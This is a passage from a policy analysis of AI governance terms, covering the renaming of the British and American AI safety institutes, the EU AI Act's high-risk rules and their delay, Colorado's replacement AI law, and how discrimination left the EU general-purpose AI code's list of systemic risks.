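The number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) noted that every G7 member had signed. This growth does not show that dropping "safety" tripled the coalition, because Bletchley was a deliberately small meeting, and both the United States and China signed there with "safety" in the summit's name. The same US administration rejected the Paris text and accepted the Indian one, although neither summit had the word in its name.

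Other explanations fit better. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. Signing it therefore committed governments to little. Its text called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", and "secure" was a word the Trump administration already liked. The US also had reasons to please its host. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India joining Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit. Fortune uses "safety commitments" for voluntary promises by AI companies that the Indian government had named "Impact Commitments".

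### The British and American institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

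Both statements could be true only if the institute had never worked on bias. Kyle came close to claiming this ten days later. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That conflicts with the 2023 remit, which lists biased outputs and discrimination among the first things to test. He may still have been right about how staff spent their time. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also described security as its focus from the start, and MacCarthy thought the old name had misled people about what it did. The remit clearly narrowed, but it is much less clear how much the daily work did.

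It was stranger for Kyle to rule out freedom of speech, because the institute's four areas for testing in 2023 did not include it. His most likely audience was in Washington, where officials were complaining about censorship. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) likewise interprets Britain's turn as alignment with US priorities.

Loss of control remained part of the institute's work. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to understanding this. Work on bias moved elsewhere in his department. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and to work on AI assurance. Neither has government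 scientists testing the most advanced models for bias, so the change was a real loss for anyone who wanted such testing.

The US institute changed its work before its name. In March 2025 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sent partner researchers a new agreement. B&T's *Trump Wants America First AI In A Bid To Remove AI Safety*, citing Wired, reported that the agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and asked them to reduce "ideological biases". Earlier versions had encouraged members to fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth.

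In June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would still test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new tasks were to assess rival countries' AI and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

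Harris's broad definition probably made this easier. In 2024, Albergotti had reported a fear that a backlash against "woke AI" would hurt work on bioweapons, and that fear was partly right. NIST deleted "safety" and "fairness" together, as though they were the same thing, but the bioweapons work continued under the heading of security.

In May 2026 NIST also took "safety" out of the name of the institute's consortium of about 280 outside organisations, but the change reveals little about the group's work. NIST attributed it to the group's "newly expanded goals", including AI adoption, according to The National (2026). But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that one of the six new task groups will study the bias and limitations of generative tools. After the 2025 agreement, "bias" in the group's work might mean racial discrimination,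 political slant or both. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, so outsiders can't easily tell which.

### Who gained and lost allies

Business groups liked the change of words. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" and cited Britain's renaming of its institute as evidence that other countries were following. But Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the British institute was still too focused on risk despite its new name.

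Rights groups objected to the narrower remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade" of ethics. The AI Now Institute, a signatory of the 2023 letter, was more guarded. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed signs that the UK institute would examine the risks of military AI, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security" and wanted testing kept separate from industry partnerships.

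These groups had never been close allies of the institute, and several had spent 2023 criticising the summit that produced it, so Britain had only limited goodwill to lose. The groups lost more, because they could no longer hold a minister to a published remit that mentioned discrimination.

Supporters of model testing lost less. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of the British renaming that "the title above the door may change" so long as the work went on, MacKenzie reported in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. He then welcomed CAISI as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A group that cares mostly about bioweapons or loss of control has little reason to worry about a label. Bias had depended on the word "safety" for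 its place in the remit, and it did not obviously fit under "security".

### "Super Intelligence" and human control

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Officials may now have to use the term even for programs that sort tax forms. People worried about extinction use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, and those who campaign against it will have to explain that they don't want to ban programs like these.

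On the same day, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Vance had mocked the word "safety" in Paris, and twenty months later his administration was asking companies for safety teams. If the audits are serious, the accord will change practice more than renaming either institute did, though the companies' commitments are voluntary.

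British Prime Minister Andy Burnham chose the word "control" in his 30 November statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

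Loss of control was one of the Bletchley summit's two subjects, so catastrophic-risk campaigners have an obvious reason to support Burnham's call. Unions could have a reason too, because the worker in the TUC's letter who is fired by an algorithm also wants a human in charge. But the rules needed to keep a model from escaping its developers are quite different from those needed to give an employee the right to a human decision, and negotiators could easily write the first and omit the second. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now his call gives that worker no new rights.

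## "High-risk" in the EU AI Act and in Colorado

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, both from May 2024, classed software that shapes hiring or dismissal as "high-risk" and set out precautions that companies would have to take with it. These laws promised more to a worker fired by an algorithm than Burnham's call for human control does. More than two years later, no company has had to take those precautions, because the EU has postponed its requirements to December 2027 at the earliest and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

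### From a word to a list

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the Act's classification rules, gives two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. One applies when the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The other concerns stand-alone software, which is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list at the back of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover the list's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Only the uses named within each area count. For example, the list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not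 software that scores a company's.

Legislators judged severity when they wrote the list, so companies don't have to measure it again. The provider, meaning the company that develops and sells a system, checks whether the system's intended purpose matches an entry. A tool that ranks applicants for a bakery job matches, but a chatbot that might help someone make a bioweapon doesn't unless its provider also intends it for a listed use (the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models). Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't change a system's class, according to the Commission's draft, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose.

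High-risk systems are legal, but providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for bias, write technical documentation, and keep logs. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. They then formally check the system against these requirements in a conformity assessment, which they do themselves for most Annex III systems. They register the system in an EU database and monitor it after sale. An employer or public body that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, and tell workers about it. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

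### The exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not cover profiling, so a listed system that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work, is always high-risk.

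In the Commission's reading of Article 6(3), a system is exempt if it meets one of the four conditions, with no separate assessment of how much harm it could do. The text itself appears to be about severity, because it exempts systems that pose no "significant risk of harm". The Commission's reading uses the conditions as a proxy for harm, on the theory that a tool with little influence on a decision can do little damage.

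The provider makes this judgement itself. Before selling the system, it must write down its reasons and register the system in the EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasoning, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. How strictly the exemption is applied therefore depends on those authorities, some of which did not yet exist when the duties were due to start.

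### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each one against the job description and shows the recruiter the top five. The tool isn't a safety component of a regulated product, so it can be high-risk only under Annex III. Point 4(a) of the Annex covers systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers this tool even though the recruiter can ignore the ranking.

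The provider might then claim the exemption. Scoring isn't a narrow procedural task, because the Commission's draft excludes tools that rank or score what they sort. The tool doesn't improve finished human work, since nobody has assessed the candidates yet, and it doesn't audit past decisions. It doesn't count as preparatory either, even though a recruiter decides afterwards, because the draft excludes any system that produces a specific evaluation of the case. Even if the provider won that argument, the tool would still be high-risk, because it predicts people's suitability from their personal data, which is profiling.

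Small changes in design give different results, as the draft's own examples show.

| What the tool does | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores CVs and lists the best five | High-risk | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
| Takes a recruiter's criteria, searches databases and returns a shortlist | High-risk | It filters people |
| Extracts information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It organises information without materially affecting selection |
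| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Not on the list | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

The second and third rows are uncomfortably similar. A recruiter who searches a CV database for "five years' experience, Python" also gets a shortlist, and most people would want the database to put the best matches first. The Commission seems unsure of its categories, since it describes the searchable database as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks.

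A provider can't fully rely on these examples. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

### What each side got

The main fight over the high-risk category was about the exemption. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had none, so every system with a listed use would have been high-risk. Business groups objected that this would catch trivial software. National governments agreed, and in December 2022 they backed a text that left out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 also let providers opt out, but required them to notify a national authority, which could object within three months. The final law dropped the notification,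 so providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt.

Civil society groups opposed any exemption. In September 2023 more than 100 of them asked legislators to restore the 2021 wording, arguing that companies should not decide whether the law applied to them. The exemption stayed, though the profiling rule and the public register limit its effect, and the example of the CV tool shows how much the profiling rule matters. The groups had more success with other demands. The law lets people complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions that high-risk systems helped to make, and it requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of these systems. But police and migration authorities, whose uses of AI were among those rights groups feared most, register their systems in a part of the database that the public can't see.

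The European Trade Union Confederation wanted a separate directive on algorithms at work, with a strong role for collective bargaining, which was more than the Act could easily provide. Parliament's text would have required employers to consult workers' representatives and seek an agreement with them before introducing a high-risk system. The final law only requires employers to inform them. Unions also secured a clause that lets member states keep or pass laws more favourable to workers, which helps most in countries where unions are already strong.

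### Stopping the clock

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. In November the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

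The official argument for delay was practical. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, starting on time would have raised costs without good reason, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise companies. There was also a broader argument about Europe's competitiveness, which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had set out in a report to the Commission.

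The practical argument has some merit, because it is hard to build a system to a standard that nobody has written. But EU institutions and governments caused much of the delay that they then cited. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, and *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, dates the first draft to 19 May. Job applicants, who had no part in this delay, have to wait for protection.

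More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had already condemned the wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights in November 2025, before the proposal came out. They didn't stop the delay, but they had more success on the register. The Commission had proposed that providers using the Article 6(3) exemption should no longer have to register their systems, which would have left outsiders unable to tell who had used it. The EU's data protection authorities advised against this in January 2026, and legislators kept the registration requirement in a simplified form. The regulation's preamble calls registration "crucial" for public accountability.

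Legislators also added a ban that the Commission hadn't proposed, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The headline of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, paired "simplification measures" with a "'nudifier' app ban". The ban was worth having and probably made the package easier to vote for, since a member who disliked the delay could still defend the result to voters. Germany's childcare reform won support in a similar way, though with a single measure instead of separate clauses.

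The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

Besides moving dates, the regulation narrows the definition of "safety component", so that software for convenience or efficiency doesn't count merely because it sits inside a regulated machine. It also moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's separate machinery rules. A less visible effect comes from an existing clause that lets a company keep selling a model without meeting the duties if it sold one unit before they started and the design does not change significantly. A CV-ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore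 stay outside the rules for years. Most software vendors update their products constantly, so the number of systems that stay outside depends on what counts as a significant change.

Critics who think the Act is too strict weren't satisfied either. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus was mostly cosmetic because it only bought time. If Raposo is right, the same companies will have the same complaint in 2027 and can cite this delay as a precedent. Rights groups seem to expect this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society was urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

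### Colorado drops the word

Colorado's 2024 act had much in common with the EU's. It defined a system as high-risk if the system made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Legislators also borrowed from the EU's exemption, leaving out systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" or detect patterns in past decisions. A tool that ranks CVs would have been high-risk under both laws for much the same reason.

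The Colorado act had a narrower aim than the EU Act, which is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Colorado's dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the other duties, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments, notices to consumers, and consumers' rights to correct data and appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties, but many businesses feared that private lawyers would find a way to sue.

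Governor Jared Polis signed the act in 2024 while asking legislators to revise it. He was worried about its effect on the state's technology companies and about its rule against discriminatory results, even unintended ones. Legislators failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, they only delayed the act's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as Government Technology reported.

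xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged Colorado's act in court on constitutional grounds. The US Justice Department joined on its side, as part of the Trump administration's wider campaign against state AI laws. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change partly to growing concern about over-regulation, and lists the EU's decision that month to delay its own rules as one sign of that concern. The delay meant that supporters of Colorado's law could no longer argue that they were following Europe.

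Colorado's new law no longer uses the term "high-risk." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarizes it as regulating "automated decision making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The law keeps the list of important decisions, the notices and the consumer rights. It mainly drops the risk-management programmes and, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the duty of care that required developers and users to prevent discrimination. A job applicant may learn that software influenced a rejection, but the employer no longer has a specific duty under this law to make sure beforehand that the software is fair. General laws against discrimination still apply.

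People disagree about how much of a defeat this is. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a shift of attention from the technology to its results. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements. EPIC's argument is stronger, because a law focused on results would have kept the duty to prevent discriminatory ones.

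Business groups continued to object after Colorado dropped the term "high-risk", criticizing the draft rules for the new law that the attorney general published in October 2026. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies needed at least twelve months after the final rules, and that the state should narrow its presumption about when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar complaints from technology companies and banks. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay also commented, asking for stronger rules. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* that the law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

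The EU's exemption also depends on the phrase "materially influencing." Colorado replaced the "high-risk" label, but its lawyers are now debating how much software must influence a decision before anyone is accountable for it, as lawyers in Brussels have since 2022.

A 2025 Maryland bill, SB 936, would have put duties similar to Colorado's on developers and users of "high-risk" AI, but it did not pass. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill that year, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. This approach to regulation ran into trouble in all three states, usually with the same kinds of businesses opposed, so it is hard to blame one badly drafted statute.

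### Why unions and rights groups gathered here

The European unions and rights groups that fought over "high-risk" had different worries, but the list covered them all. Unions cared about hiring and dismissal, digital rights groups about face recognition, migrants' groups about border controls, and consumer groups about credit and insurance. Each could defend its own entry without persuading the others that it was the most important. Although the phrase is vague, the alliance formed around particulars, as Sunstein recommends, so "high-risk" is less like a coalition magnet than it first looks.

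The exemption applied to all eight areas, so it created a loophole for both hiring software and border software. This gave groups working on different issues a shared reason to oppose it, which may be why the 2023 appeal drew so many signatures.

But a list of high-risk uses also unites opponents, because every entry affects an industry. Colorado's list gave lenders, insurers, hospitals, landlords and employers a reason to join technology companies in opposing the law. Most of these businesses did not object to AI regulation in general until it covered their own decisions. Such a list probably creates opponents about as fast as supporters, and in Colorado the opponents had more money and, by 2026, the support of the federal government.

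Campaigners on catastrophic risk had less reason to join. They worry about abilities a system may have whether or not anyone wants them, such as escaping human control, and a list of intended uses is a poor tool for addressing those. The Future of Life Institute lobbied instead for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. It has kept following the rest of the law, and it publishes the newsletter that reported civil society's call for enforcement and a copy of the Omnibus (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

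These two efforts may well have competed for negotiators' time in the last weeks of 2023, as the distraction claim would suggest, since general-purpose models took up much of the final talks. But the exemption was already in both the governments' and Parliament's texts by June of that year, so the late attention to powerful models can't explain why rights groups lost on it. Rights groups might have gained from an ally with different contacts. The two sets of worries clearly overlap in only one area of Annex III, critical infrastructure, where a faulty system controlling water, gas or electricity could hurt many people at once.

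## "Systemic risk" in the EU code for general-purpose AI

The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and legislators added a chapter on them. It requires companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act defines the term but has no definitive list of the risks companies should look for. The European Commission left that to a voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Every draft required companies to assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The first two drafts also required them to assess large-scale discrimination, and civil society groups protested when the third did not.

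### Earlier meanings of the term

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where economists came to use it for the danger that a whole system breaks down, rather than one part of it. The breakdown spreads by contagion, as in the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. After the 2008 crisis, the EU put a version of this idea into law. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) quotes the definition, which concerns disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the EU's internal market and the wider economy.

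The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses "systemic risk" more broadly. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to health, children and victims of gender-based violence. The harm doesn't have to spread from one institution to another, because a platform that large can do a lot of damage by itself. The clause on fundamental rights explicitly covers discrimination.

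Civil rights groups often use "systemic" for injustice built into institutions. Hacker and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, in which software trained on biased records entrenches the bias by directing police resources according to those records. This is nearly the reverse of the financial meaning, which refers to the failure of a system, as in a banking crisis. The policing software causes harm while everything is working normally.

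### The AI Act's definition and its threshold

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act borrows from finance and platform law. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it. But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

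Regulators can't easily measure all this for every new model, so they presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to *Article 51*, the European Commission's online copy of the classification rule. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimal points, and 10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion of them. A chip that did a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips working together would take less than twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

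The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, whereas the casualty figures in some American state laws measure the harm a model might do. Legislators meant it as a first attempt, and Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for adjusting it as technology changes. The experts who drafted the code's safety rules wrote in 2025 that the threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed but might soon cover hundreds. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because a small model running inside critical infrastructure could do serious damage while falling far below 10²⁵ operations.

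The word "specific" is harder to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues describe three readings. If it refers to the type of danger, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and produce biased text. If it refers to the level of danger, a risk qualifies when the most advanced models make it significantly worse. On the loosest reading, a risk only has to come from something advanced models can do, including ordinary things like writing text, so discrimination qualifies easily. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the second prevails, partly because of guidelines from the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

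That reading fits the risk of bioweapons, since a more capable model is likely to be more useful to an attacker. The evidence on bias is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit prejudice in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. Hacker and colleagues argue that discrimination still qualifies, because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. That is a good reason to worry about those models, but wide use isn't a capability, and a mediocre model used in every recruitment office would discriminate on the same scale. The definition also oddly excludes any harm that old and new models cause to the same degree, however large it is.

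### How discrimination came off the list

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, according to the law firms Latham & Watkins and Gilbert + Tobin. The table shows which risks each version required companies to assess.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; discrimination | Compulsory, if large-scale |
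| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human oversight; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination | Compulsory, if large-scale and illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a second, optional list |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

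The second draft limited the entry to "illegal" discrimination, but MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* still lists it among the risks that companies must treat as systemic. Few people seem to have found this strange at the time. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), published the same month, gave its participants four categories of the Act's systemic risks, including harmful bias and discrimination.

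The code had always separated the main risks from others that companies might consider. In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination into the second group. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* pointed out that they also changed that group's label from "additional" to "optional".

The final text partly retreats from this. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part of the code that deals with systemic risk, lists four "specified" risks that companies must always assess. Companies must also search for others, starting from five types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights. The examples they must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment and "non-human welfare". A company that identifies one of these as a systemic risk must analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable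 and hold back the model if it isn't.

But a company only has to do this if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It can consider discrimination, decide that its model is no more biased than older ones, and stop there, which it can't do with bioweapons. It must also define measurable levels of danger for each specified risk, but may use looser criteria for other risks. The compulsory list does mention bias, in one clause about manipulation that exploits people's "protected characteristics".

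The public announcement of the final code gave a different impression by listing fundamental rights first among its examples of systemic risk, before chemical weapons and loss of control. The European Office of Cyprus reproduces the announcement in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### The arguments over the list

Rights groups based their main objection on the Act itself. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), notes that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. It attributes their removal to a narrow interpretation in which high-impact capabilities must directly cause the harm. A coalition objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that the drafters had reduced protections against child sexual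 abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to defend human rights, wanted a standard risk assessment that didn't depend on each company's discretion.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had joined three of the four groups working on the code, complained that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Its founder, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the objection didn't come only from people who dismiss talk of extreme risks.

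The chairs of the drafting groups, who included Yoshua Bengio, a signatory of both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had a different concern. In a statement published with the final code, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter said they had written it for only about 5 to 15 companies, because the core of the Act's definition is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They wanted the Commission to confirm this reading and update the threshold. They also acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", without mentioning discrimination.

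The chairs' position makes sense if the aim is to demand a lot from a few companies. The chapter requires outside evaluators, protection against theft of the model and a formal decision about risk before release. If ordinary harms counted as systemic, hundreds of developers might have to meet these requirements, and they would press for weaker rules. The chapter also cites "international approaches" as a basis for its list of four risks, and the Act tells the AI Office to take such approaches into account. The best-known ones came from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, where governments concentrated on misuse and loss of control. The British government's choice of agenda in 2023 may therefore have had some influence on what American companies must test for in Europe.

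The drafters could also argue that discrimination depends on how people use a model, and that the Act's "high-risk" rules already covered hiring and credit. This argument was stronger in July 2025, before legislators postponed those rules to December 2027. Until then, neither part of the Act guarantees that anyone will check for bias.

The short list suited industry. According to Hacker and colleagues, adding fundamental rights would have created more uncertainty for companies and made their costs harder to calculate. When the European Commission announced the third draft, it offered model developers and national governments dedicated workshops, but said only that the chairs "plan" to invite civil society to additional ones. This suggests companies had somewhat better access, but it isn't evidence that they got discrimination removed from the list. Companies were unhappy with other parts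 of the code, especially the chapter on copyright.

### Who signed

The code is voluntary, but companies that refuse to sign it must still comply with the Act and prove their compliance some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

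The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, and notes that xAI signed only part of the code. Many signatories are small companies that probably don't have a model with systemic risk, so the list of four risks has no practical effect on them.

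Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, who had replaced Nick Clegg as its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Meta leader had signed the 2023 extinction statement either. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

Elon Musk's xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which it considered harmful to innovation. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company's explanation that "xAI supports AI safety". Users of Musk's platform X later used xAI's model, Grok, to make non-consensual sexual images on a large scale. Hacker and colleagues consider this a nearly perfect example of a systemic risk that arises when a company combines a model with a platform.

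The coalition that wrote to Virkkunen had warned about this kind of abuse about nine months before the Grok scandal. A stricter list might have forced xAI to look for the problem. But the Act's definition would have been an obstacle because, as Hacker and colleagues note, much less advanced image generators can also "undress" people. In 2026, legislators banned systems that do this outright, which avoided the question of whether the risk was systemic.

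### Whether the shared term hid a disagreement

The term "systemic risk" helped to hide a disagreement, but its definition mattered more. The Act uses both "fundamental rights" and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the same sentence. Rights groups could support that sentence because of the first phrase, and people worried about extreme risks could support it because of the second. Sunstein's "margin of safety" worked in a similar way.

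Having to write a list eventually exposed the conflict. The first two drafts put both kinds of risk on the compulsory list, so each side got what it wanted. The conflict became public when the drafters applied the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced models. Participants can't have been entirely surprised, since Hacker and colleagues describe "considerable tension" in the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme risks.

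Unlike the code, Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, was part of the law, so unions and rights groups could see before the vote whether it covered their concerns. Legislators could also have included a clause on whether large-scale bias from general-purpose models counts as a systemic risk, though arguing over it might have endangered a compromise they reached only in the last weeks of 2023.

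The episode offers some support for the distraction claim, since rights groups lost a protection in a text partly written by people who worry about extinction. But the list had room for a fifth risk, and checking for bioweapons didn't prevent anyone from checking for bias. Discrimination was removed because of a narrow reading of the law, which companies had reason to welcome, and not because officials were too busy with other risks. This better fits Chen's warning that the "safety" label would favour harms that technical tests can measure.

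### Enforcement since August 2026

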